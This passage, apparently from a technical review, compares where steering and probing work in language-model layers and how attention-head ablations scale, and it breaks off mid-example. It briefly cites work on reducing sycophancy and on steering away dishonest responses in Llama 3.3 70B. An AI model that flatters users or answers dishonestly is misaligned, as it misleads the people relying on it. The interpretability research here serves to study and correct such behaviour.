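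The reasoning starts from an approximation. Write C(h) for the token scores that the output projection gives to a hidden state h. If C is roughly linear, then adding a steering vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering raises the probability of a target word only if C(d) ranks that word highly. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector for odd versus even numbers ranks "odd" below 13,000th place among about 256,000 tokens, and adding it changes the word's probability by less than 0.01. The approximation leaves out everything that the layers between the edit and the output do, so it should be most accurate near the end of the network.

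Billa tested five kinds of prompt on Gemma 2 2B, such as sums, capitals, and sequences of days or months. Accessibility was zero at layers 0 to 15 of 26 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed a similar pattern. For the sequence prompts, adding the vector for "November" at the best layer raised the probability of that word by 0.35. Adding it at the layer where a trained probe was most accurate raised the probability by 0.004.

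The trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, even though steering at the early layers did nothing. Billa attributes the high accuracy to the model's width, arguing that 2,304 dimensions give a linear probe enough freedom to separate any two groups. That would explain a perfect score on the training prompts, but not high accuracy on the held-out prompts Billa used to test the probe.

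Unequal group sizes are a more likely explanation. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have "November" as the answer. If the probe had to separate the same two groups as the steering vector, always answering "no" would be 98% accurate for sequences, 90% for geography and 88% for arithmetic. The failure of early steering does not depend on the probe, but the 93% figure is weak evidence that the early layers contained the concept. Billa also added each vector without rescaling it, so the steering strength differed between layers.

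The diagnostic may not help much more in choosing a layer than the advice to steer near the end. Always steering at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B would have given 79% to 100% of the best possible effect for each of the five kinds of prompt. But accessibility does provide some information that depth doesn't. After controlling for layer number, Billa found a partial correlation of 0.51 between accessibility and the steering effect across layers and kinds of prompt.

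Accessibility is more useful for predicting which concepts respond to steering. Billa built 25 two-answer concepts, such as "Europe or Asia" and "hot or cold", with matching templates and group sizes. In each of five models, a concept's peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both values are close to zero. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, and above 0.8 in the other three models.

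Billa also ran 23 of these concepts on five Pythia models.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak accessibility | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts with accessibility above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean change in probability from steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of accessibility and steering | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

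Accessibility rises steadily with model size and then levels off, but the steering effect doesn't follow the same pattern. Billa describes the effect as growing about 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but almost all of that growth had happened by 410M, where the effect was as large as at 6.9B. Billa counts a concept as "steerable" if its accessibility is above 0.1, whether or not steering actually changed it.

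The series does not show whether the best layer changes with model size, because each figure is a maximum over layers and Billa does not list which layer produced it. Depth also does not always increase with size in Pythia, since the 1B model has 16 layers and the 410M model has 24.

### A steering layer that looks constant

The strongest claim for a stable steering layer comes from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, in which Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. For reading, they trained a probe on the activations for audio clips or images and tested it on text. For steering, they added an emotion's direction at one layer with a dose of 12% and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the model's reply.

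| Model | Layers | Best depth for reading | Best depth for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

(Wang and colleagues assign the last layer a depth of 1.00, so their values are up to 0.04 higher than a layer's number divided by the total.)

The best reading layer ranges over most of the network, while the best steering layer stays between 0.48 and 0.74 of the network's depth. Wang and colleagues call this steering zone an architectural invariant. But the contrast depends entirely on MiniCPM, where steering did not work. When they added the joy direction at four layers of MiniCPM at once, the classifier's joy score rose by 0.022, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.122. The same intervention raised it by 0.549 in Qwen and 0.415 in Phi-4. If steering has no effect in MiniCPM,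 the position of its best steering layer is mostly noise, and a layer picked at random would fall in that range about a quarter of the time.

In the two models that clearly responded, the best steering layers are 0.26 apart and the best reading layers are 0.19 apart, so they give no reason to think the steering layer is more stable. In both models, the best steering layer comes well before the best reading layer, which supports the mismatch between them.

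The best steering layers are 20, 15 and 19, which differ by at most five layers. Because the models all have between 28 and 36 layers, the data can't show whether a constant relative depth or a constant layer number fits better. In an 80-layer model, a relative depth of 0.6 would be about layer 48, while a constant layer number would be somewhere between 15 and 20.

Wang and colleagues also report that steering in the best zone is about 26 times as strong as at Qwen's best reading layer, but this compares editing four layers with editing one. When only one layer was edited at a time, the effect was 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a ratio of about seven. This ratio is also uncertain, because the confidence interval at layer 18 includes zero in that experiment and the effect at layer 27 was no larger than a random direction's.

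The reading and steering curves are correlated across layers, at 0.45 in Qwen, 0.55 in Phi-4 and 0.36 in MiniCPM. The criteria for a mismatch, set in advance, were a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion.

### A two-factor formula and where it fails

To explain the mismatch, Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs a concept that the model already represents well and enough remaining layers to act on the edit. Their formula for the steering effect at layer L is

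steering(L) ∝ max(0, r(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here r(L) is the probe's accuracy, L_max is the number of the last layer, θ is the minimum accuracy and τ is the minimum number of remaining layers. The first factor usually grows with depth and the second shrinks, so their product can peak at an intermediate layer.

The formula has two adjustable parameters, θ and τ, which were fitted separately for each model. It predicted the peak at layer 20 in Qwen, which was correct, and at layer 16 in Phi-4, which was one layer too late. In MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was at layer 19. The two close matches are not very informative, because the formula uses two adjustable parameters to predict one layer.

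No choice of θ and τ could have corrected this, because the formula never puts the best steering layer after the best reading layer. After the probe's most accurate layer, the first factor can't exceed its earlier maximum and the second keeps falling. Wang and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM has another limit, specific to that model, on how early steering can work, but the model hardly responded to steering, so there may be nothing to explain.

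Sadeghi and Becker's results are a better test because steering worked in all three of their models. Steering peaks before reading for truthfulness, which fits the formula, but after reading for sentiment in every model, which contradicts it. A shortage of remaining layers does not seem to be the main constraint, at least for sentiment.

### Next words and whole answers

The three steering studies seem to disagree about where to steer. The effects appear near the end of the network in Billa's study, in the middle or somewhat later in Wang and colleagues' study, and at different depths for different concepts in Sadeghi and Becker's study. Differences in how the studies measure success may explain much of this disagreement.

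Billa measured the probability of one particular next word, and Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment measure also concerned the next word. A late edit can change that word's score almost directly, and few later layers can interfere. However, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness measure depended on the likelihood of a whole answer, and Wang and colleagues scored up to 80 generated tokens. To change a whole answer, an edit probably has to influence how the model processes the question, which requires layers after the edit.

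The logit lens results fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically enters the top 50 candidates only at layer 23, but steering works best at about layer 19. By Billa's criterion, layer 19 should be a poor place to steer, because the output projection can't yet decode the emotion there. Wang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the logit lens, that steering works best before the model's prediction settles on a word.

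Billa's tests at the middle layer fit the same explanation. To replace "London" with "Paris" as the next word, he had to steer at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B. Steering at the middle layer had no effect in either model. But in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the direction for refusing harmful requests worked at the middle layer, and refusal is a way of responding rather than a single word. Measuring one concept in both ways at every layer would test the explanation directly, but no study has done this yet.

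### The best direction differs too

Moving to another layer does not make the best probe a good steering vector. Earlier comparisons, including one by Li and colleagues, found that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe, as Sadeghi and Becker note. To find out where between the two each use works best, they constructed a series of directions from one to the other,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

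where v is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w is close to the best linear probe. When λ is very large, it points along v.

The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. For example, suppose v = (3, 1) and the noise has variance 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The best probe, Σ⁻¹v, points along (1, 3) because the first dimension is noisier. It reaches an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for v, and its cosine similarity with v is 0.6. If only the component along v changes the model's behaviour, a steering vector along the probe has 60% of the effect of one of the same length along v.

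To keep the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker matched the directions on side effects, measured by how much steering changed next-token predictions for 200 neutral sentences. They used a depth of 0.44 for the main tests. In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was at least ten times as large as the best value for reading.

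For truthfulness, the best probe changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A direction between them steered 27% to 56% better, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for reading and steering.

In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for reading. Researchers often read with a trained probe and steer with a difference of means, as Wang and colleagues did, so a mismatch between the best reading and steering layers can come from the different directions as well as from the layers themselves. The separation curves in Henry's study use the difference of means for reading, which is another reason their peaks need not match those of a trained probe.

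### Does either layer move with size?

None of these studies plots the best relative depth against model size within one family. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested three with at most about 9 billion, each from a different family. Henry's collection covers the widest range of sizes, but he tested how size relates to the number of peaks. For reading, the best evidence across sizes still comes from Chen and colleagues, who found similar average head-probe curves for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

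Billa's comparison of Gemma 2 2B with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters shows that an apparent trend with model size can depend on whether depth is measured in layers or as a fraction of the model's total. Accessibility for geography prompts peaks at layer 25 in all four models. Because the 2B model has 26 layers, Qwen2.5 7B has 28, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have 32, the peak's relative depth falls from 0.96 in the small model to between 0.78 and 0.89 in the larger ones. Arithmetic prompts show the opposite pattern. Their peak moves from layer 23 to between 26 and 30, but its relative depth hardly changes, from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.94.

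The distance from the output is a third possible scale. Billa's edits that turned "London" into "Paris" worked three layers before the last in Gemma 2 2B and two before the last in OLMo 2 1B. These layers are at relative depths of 0.85 and 0.81, so both scales describe these small models equally well. The two scales give different layers in an 80-layer model, where a relative depth of 0.83 is about layer 66 and three layers before the last is layer 76.

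The available evidence for production models is much less precise. Billa cites Anthropic's work on 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found the representations mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Henry describes the same representations as stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Neither gives a layer number, and both descriptions fit almost any of the reading curves from the much smaller open models.

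## Do larger models rely on fewer or more heads?

Experiments that remove attention heads show no consistent trend in whether larger models rely on more or fewer heads. As model size increases, the number of heads that matter for a behaviour sometimes rises while their share of all heads falls. The task, the model family and what counts as a single removal can affect the result as much as size does.

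### Removing heads in order of importance

The usual measure of causal concentration is a top-k ablation curve. The experimenter ranks the heads, for example by how much accuracy falls after removing each one alone, then removes the top k heads together for increasing values of k and plots the drop in performance against k. Performance drops quickly if the behaviour depends on a few heads, and slowly if many heads each contribute a little. Using the same texts for the ranking and the curve exaggerates the concentration, because some heads rank high on those texts by luck.

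A greedy version ranks the remaining heads again after each removal. This can find backup heads, but it takes many more runs of the model.

Removing enough heads harms almost any behaviour, so the experimenter also needs a curve for random heads. If removing ten top-ranked heads lowers accuracy by 40 points and removing ten random heads lowers it by 6, only the other 34 points are evidence that the top-ranked heads are special. The random heads should ideally come from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, since damage to the first few layers can affect nearly everything a model does.

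Comparisons across model sizes should include k both as a count and as a share of all heads, because either number alone could be misleading. Suppose a larger model has twice as many heads as a smaller one. If it had two half-strength heads in place of each head in the smaller model, the number of heads needed to break a behaviour would double, but the share would stay the same. If it instead kept the same important heads and used the new ones for other things, the count would stay the same and the share would halve.

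Shares also depend on how many heads do nothing useful. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for heads with unusually small outputs in 14 models. On average, setting more than 12% of heads to zero kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, within 1% of the original. The inactive heads differed from one input to the next. If one model has proportionally more inactive heads than another, the same share of all its heads is a larger share of its working heads.

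### Three circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests whether model size or attention design better predicts how concentrated a circuit is, where a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. It compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

The first task was to complete sentences with the right name, as in the earlier example about Anna and Paul. The second used random tokens in which a pair AB appears early and A appears again at the end, so the model should predict B. The third was to recall facts from a set of 493 with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh counted how many ablations it took to cause 80% damage. The fact task has two columns because he tested each model both on all the facts it recalled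 correctly and on the facts that every model in its family recalled correctly.

| Model | Total heads | Names | Repetition | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | no ability | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
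| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needs at most six ablations, while Pythia needs up to 135. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits and that attention design matters more than size.

Size has no consistent effect within Pythia. For repetition, the number of heads the model relies on rises from 22 at 1.4B to 28 at 6.9B, which Venkatesh describes as a more distributed circuit. But their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%, because the larger model has almost three times as many heads in total. For facts that the whole family knows, the count falls from 135 to 50 and then rises to 93 as model size increases, while the share falls from 94% to 13% to 9%.

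The fact results for Pythia 6.9B are hard to interpret. Breaking 80% of all the facts it knows takes four ablations, but breaking 80% of the easier, shared ones takes 93. This may be partly because the model is less confident about the harder facts. The right answer's score leads by an average of 0.65 on all the facts it knows and 1.10 on the shared ones, so a smaller disturbance can change many of the harder answers. The number of heads needed to break 80% of the facts therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on how many heads carried the answers.

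Two of the reported figures also seem incompatible. Removing all the heads in layer 16 reportedly causes 100% damage on the facts the model knows, but removing all the heads in any single layer reportedly causes at most 30% damage on the shared facts. The shared facts are a subset of the facts the model knows, so the figures can't both be right if they refer to accuracy.

Venkatesh also reports that the same heads matter for both sets of facts in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, and takes this as a sign that circuits under grouped-query attention are more stable. But the test was easier for Qwen2.5 because its two sets overlap much more. The shared facts make up 70% of those that Qwen2.5 7B gets right, compared with 24% for Pythia 6.9B.

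### What counts as one ablation

One ablation in Qwen2.5 appears to remove several heads. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of values, so seven heads share each set. Venkatesh ablated values, and notes that ablating one set affects every head that uses it. In each of the three Qwen2.5 models, the five top-ranked heads for the name task share one set.

The contrast between the families shrinks when we count the heads that each ablation affects, and at the larger sizes it reverses for two of the three tasks. For names, one ablation in Qwen2.5 7B affects seven heads, or 0.9% of the total, while the three heads in Pythia 6.9B make up 0.3%. For repetition, six ablations in Qwen2.5 7B could affect up to 42 heads, or 5.4%, compared with 2.7% in Pythia 6.9B. For facts that the whole family knows, Qwen2.5 7B still looks far more concentrated, at 0.9% compared with 9%.

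An experimenter could make the comparison fairer by setting the output of each Qwen2.5 head to zero separately, leaving the shared values in place for the other heads. Another way is to remove Pythia heads in blocks of six or seven.

### A bottleneck for facts

The clearest change with size in Qwen2.5 is that factual recall depends much more on layer 0 attention in the 1.5B and 7B models than in the 0.5B model. In the 0.5B model, the most important head is in layer 4, and ablating layer 0 lowers accuracy by 36%. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important heads are in layer 0, and the same ablation lowers accuracy by 97% and 93%. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, in which recall depends on a single bottleneck above a certain size.

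It isn't clear that the number of heads changes with model size. The results table lists one ablation for the 0.5B model, but the discussion of the transition gives eight. If the table is correct, the bottleneck moves to a different layer without becoming narrower. The paper's text also attributes some percentages to one set of values in layer 0, while the table attributes the same percentages to all of that layer's heads. Three models, one on one side of the change and two on the other, are too few to tell whether the transition is sudden or gradual.

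A dependence on layer 0 could also mean that removing its heads damages the model in general, since every later layer builds on layer 0's output. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. A more informative control would be to remove the layer 0 heads and test an unrelated ability.

### Can two families isolate the effect of architecture?

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods as well as in their attention. Venkatesh acknowledges this and considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation, but says only matched models trained with and without it could settle the question. The prompts also differed. For the facts, Pythia continued a sentence, while Qwen2.5 answered a question.

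*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial check, because all six models it compares use grouped-query attention. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923?" They then swapped the two numbers, so the correct answer became "no", and patched in one head's output from the "yes" run. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the model's preference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "yes".

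| Model | Largest head effect | Second largest | Largest as share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.317 | 0.277 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.371 | 0.204 | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.332 | 0.168 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.217 | 0.126 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.232 | 0.090 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.083 | 0.070 | 16% |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads produce the answer in the Qwen models, while many heads contribute in Llama and Gemma. If so, grouped-query attention alone is not enough to concentrate a circuit in a few heads. But the head effects support the contrast with Qwen only for Gemma. The top head's effect is larger in Llama 3 8B than in Qwen2.5 7B, relative to both the second head and the top ten.

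The other evidence comes from PCA plots of the hidden state. In the Qwen models, the "yes" and "no" prompts form separate groups only after the layer with the most important heads. In Llama 3 8B they are already separate at layer 13, before the top head in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B they begin to separate around layer 18, before the top head in layer 25. The top heads in these two models therefore seem to pass on a signal that earlier components produced. PCA can miss such a signal, though, so a probe might also find it earlier in the Qwen models.

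The comparison gives little evidence on whether larger models rely on fewer or more heads. Gemma 2 9B is the largest model and its reliance is the most spread out across heads, but it is the only Gemma model, so this could reflect its family rather than its size. Within the Qwen families, the top head's share falls from 43% to 21% between Qwen2.5 3B and 7B but rises from 21% to 32% between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B.

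### Finding important heads with a hundred tests

Testing every head separately in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 evaluations, and a greedy search for five heads takes 5,120. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 100 evaluations in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when almost all the numbers are zero.

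In each evaluation they set the outputs of a random selection of heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, they removed about 2% of the heads at a time, so each evaluation left out about 20 heads and each head was missing from about two of the 100 evaluations. They then fitted the equation

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y lists the measured accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, and ε is the error. Each row of Φ records which heads were missing in one evaluation, and x contains the effect of each head. There are 1,024 effects and only 100 measurements, so many values of x would fit. Bair and colleagues used Lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the effects and so sets most of them to zero. The task appears to need the heads with the most negative effects.

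The compressed-sensing search assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. The second assumption fails if two heads can replace each other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were still close to those of the slower searches. Removing the five heads it found lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for those found by testing every head once and 55.4 for those found by the greedy search.

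Averaged over three random seeds, removing five heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 78.5% to 37.8%, while removing five random heads lowered it by about six points. Removing the original five lowered scores on four general tests by an average of one point. Two heads, in layers 15 and 16, accounted for most of the GSM8K loss. According to earlier research that Bair and colleagues cite, one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The task's heads are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept them but lost most of the others performed poorly.

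### Do five heads matter more in larger models?

Bair and colleagues repeated the search for four tasks in six models and concluded that abilities are more localised in larger models. They based this on the number of points lost, but smaller models often have fewer points to lose, so the share of the original score lost is a fairer measure.

| Share of score lost after removing five heads | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
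|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69% | 62% | 52% | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| Code | 21% | 23% | 20% | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Swearing | 73% | 36% | 80% | 22% | 61% | 33% |
| Rhyming | 79% | 30% | 28% | 60% | 71% | 53% |

Larger models do not consistently rely on fewer or more heads across the tasks. For code, the difference between model families is far larger than any difference between sizes. Grouped-query attention cannot explain this family difference either, because all six models use it.

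The apparent decline for mathematics in Llama may come from the search. Bair and colleagues used 200 evaluations for the 1B and 3B models but only 100 for the 8B model, which has more heads to search. With 100 evaluations, the search found on average only one of the two heads that ranked highest when they tested every head separately. With 300, removing the top five heads lowered the 8B model's score by 67%, almost as much as in the 1B model.

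The five heads are 1.0% of all heads in Llama 1B but 0.5% in Llama 8B, so a similar loss from the same number of heads means mathematics depends on a smaller share of the larger model's heads. We would expect the opposite if the ability became more diffuse with size, but this is only one task in one model family.

### Heads that almost every task needs

The search also found a few heads that several unrelated tasks depend on. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, all of which are in the first two layers, and exclude them from the task results. Removing one of them, head 29 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the average mathematics score by 81 points, almost to zero, and the average on the general tests by 38 points. The model then often repeated the same sentence or answered different questions with the same program.

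Universal heads may also explain the bottleneck in Qwen2.5. Bair and colleagues found one, head 3 in layer 0, in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. Removing it lowered scores by 40.5 points in mathematics and 43.5 in code. Head 3 shares its values with the other heads from 0 to 6, and this group contains the top heads for names and facts in Venkatesh's study of Qwen2.5 7B. The bottleneck may therefore be a group of heads that many tasks need, rather than a circuit for facts. In that case, its importance would not show that the larger model stores or retrieves facts in one place.

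An experimenter who excludes every head that affects several tasks could miss one that is essential to the task under study. It is safer to report the curve both with and without these heads.

### Knowledge that no longer depends on one head

The best evidence here that larger models rely on more heads comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing one head in layer 0 lowered scores on all three subjects and on MMLU to roughly 25%, chance level with four options. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing either of two heads in layer 0 had the same effect. Scores on most other tasks hardly changed.

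Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that heads specialised for each kind of knowledge may appear only in larger models, while small models answer multiple-choice questions using shared heads. But they did not find effective specialised heads either. Removing the five top-ranked heads in the 8B model lowered the score by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in computer security. These results fit an ability spread across many heads better than one that depends on a few specialised heads.

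The heads in the smaller models may carry the answer format rather than the knowledge. Removing the same heads left scores almost unchanged on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Evaluation software usually compares the letters A to D on MMLU but whole answers on ARC, so these heads may help the model choose a letter. If so, the ability to choose a letter, rather than the knowledge, spreads across more heads between 3B and 8B. An experimenter could test this by asking the same WMDP questions without answer options and repeating the ablation.

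### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The kind of head that matters can also change with model size. A model can often continue a pattern from examples in its prompt, such as several words with their opposites, without further training. This ability is called in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of head that might produce it.

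An induction head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. To measure this, Yin and Steinhardt gave models a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head's induction score is how strongly it attends, from a token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

A function-vector head carries information about the task itself. To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted each head's average output into the model, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Adding the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

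Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by either score and compared the result with removing random heads. Because some heads score high on both measures, they also tried removing heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads.

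In the 70-million-parameter model, removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads did similar damage. As models grew, removing function-vector heads became the more damaging of the two, by a widening margin. Above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

The larger models still depended on a small share of their heads, but on different ones. Someone who ablated only induction heads across model sizes would see ablation lose its effect and might conclude that in-context learning had spread across many heads. An experiment on size should therefore search for the important heads again in each model.

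The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on tasks similar to those in the final test, whereas the induction score measures only attention. The result also depends on the definition of in-context learning. Some earlier research measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though their lead shrank as models got larger.

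Function-vector scores show no clear trend with size. The highest are in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, whose heads have 256 and 128 dimensions, while most other models of about that size have heads with 64 to 80. Adding the function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have 80 dimensions. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that heads that are wide for the model's size may produce stronger function vectors. They call this evidence preliminary, and Llama 2 7B has low scores even though its heads have 128 dimensions.

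### Opposing heads can hide each other

An ablation curve can stay flat even when the removed heads matter, because their effects can cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied tasks in which Pythia models had to infer a rule from four examples. Some of the heads that responded to the examples supported the correct answer, while others suppressed it.

In Pythia 410M, removing eight supporting heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability lead over the wrong one by 0.25. Removing six suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing all fourteen barely changed it. Someone who ranked heads by the absolute size of their effects and removed them as one group could conclude that none mattered. Plotting separate curves for supporting and suppressing heads avoids this problem.

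The joint effect also varied between sizes without a clear trend. On the same task, it was −0.43 in Pythia 1B and −0.13 in Pythia 1.4B. The effect may be larger in Pythia 1B partly because Wang removed a larger share of its heads. Wang removed 13 or 14 heads from each of the three models, which was 10% of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B but less than 4% of the heads in each of the others.

### The most consistent heads are rarely the causal ones

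*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) casts doubt on shortlisting heads by probe accuracy. It covers seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. Each relation appeared in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple choice.

They ranked all heads in two ways. The first ranking used activation patching, as for function vectors, to measure each head's causal effect. The second used RSA to score how consistently a head encodes a relation across prompt formats, based on whether its outputs are more alike for prompts that share the relation. They call the top heads in the second ranking concept-vector heads.

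| Model | Total heads | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 100s | Expected by chance in both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The two rankings share very few of their top heads, though more than chance would produce. The overlap among the top 100 heads is smaller in larger models, mostly because 100 heads are a smaller share of the total. Among the top 2% of heads, the overlap is 5% in Llama 3.1 8B (20 heads) and 6% in Llama 3.1 70B (100 heads).

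Function-vector heads encode the relation but mix it with the format. Their vectors for "opposite" from English questions and from multiple-choice questions are nearly perpendicular. Patching outputs from one format into another still identified the function-vector heads and not the concept-vector heads. However, this test requires a head to restore a task that the shuffled prompt no longer shows. Concept-vector heads could still influence the answer when the task was already present in the prompt, so they have some causal effect.

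The consistency score does not measure probe accuracy, so these claims about probes are inferences. A probe trained on a single format could score well on function-vector heads, because their outputs separate the relations within that format. A probe trained on several formats would probably score higher on concept-vector heads, because a single direction has to work for all the formats. A more general probe is usually better for reading concepts, but it could therefore be worse at finding the heads that drive the output.

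The heads with the best probe scores and the heads that causally affect the behaviour occur in similar layers, so probe scores may still help to narrow down the layer. Within that layer, testing every head causally is safer than testing only those with the best probe scores. A shortlist based on probe scores could leave out the few heads that produce the behaviour, and the resulting curve could then show little damage. A shortlist of fixed length also covers a smaller share of the heads in a larger model, so it may miss more of the causal heads there and make the behaviour seem to depend on more heads than it does.

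## Is it better to steer attention heads or hidden states?

Genadi and colleagues reduced sycophancy more by steering selected attention heads than by steering the hidden state, but they tested only two small models and tuned the head edits more thoroughly. Any fixed edit to a head can also be made as an edit to the hidden state, so the advantage must come from the vectors used, the steering strength or the number of layers edited. No study appears to have compared the two methods across model sizes.

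### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

Most head steering follows Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make Llama models more truthful. The method needs a few hundred questions with true and false answers. The researcher runs the model on each question-answer pair, records every head's output at the last token, and trains a separate linear probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. The researcher then ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples and keeps the top K.

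Each selected head k gets its own direction uₖ, a vector of length 1 that usually points along the difference of means. The researcher also measures σₖ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. While the model writes its answer, the method changes each selected head at every generated token:

zₖ → zₖ + ασₖuₖ

Multiplying by σₖ adjusts the edit to each head's scale, so one value of α can work for all K heads. Li and colleagues found that choosing α involves a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness.

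The edits are often much larger than the natural difference between true and false answers. With equal numbers of each, the two averages can be at most 2σ apart, because the gap between them adds to the overall spread. With α = 15, the method therefore moves each head's output at least 7.5 times the distance between the averages.

### One direction at one layer

Steering the hidden state at one layer takes fewer steps, because the researcher chooses only the layer, the direction and the strength.

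*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a LessWrong post, does this with a single direction at layer 26 of Llama 3.3 70B. The direction comes from a classifier that separates honest from dishonest responses. A steering strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two groups' averages. The post also includes selective methods, which use the classifier's decision boundary and edit only some activations.

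A strength of 1 in this method is a different amount from α = 1 in Inference-Time Intervention, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which location is more sensitive.

### Rewriting a head edit as a hidden-state edit

As the head-sum formula implies, adding a vector v to the output of head k adds vWₖ to the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has four numbers and a head has two, with this slice of W_O:

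W₁ = [1 0 0 1; 0 1 0 0]

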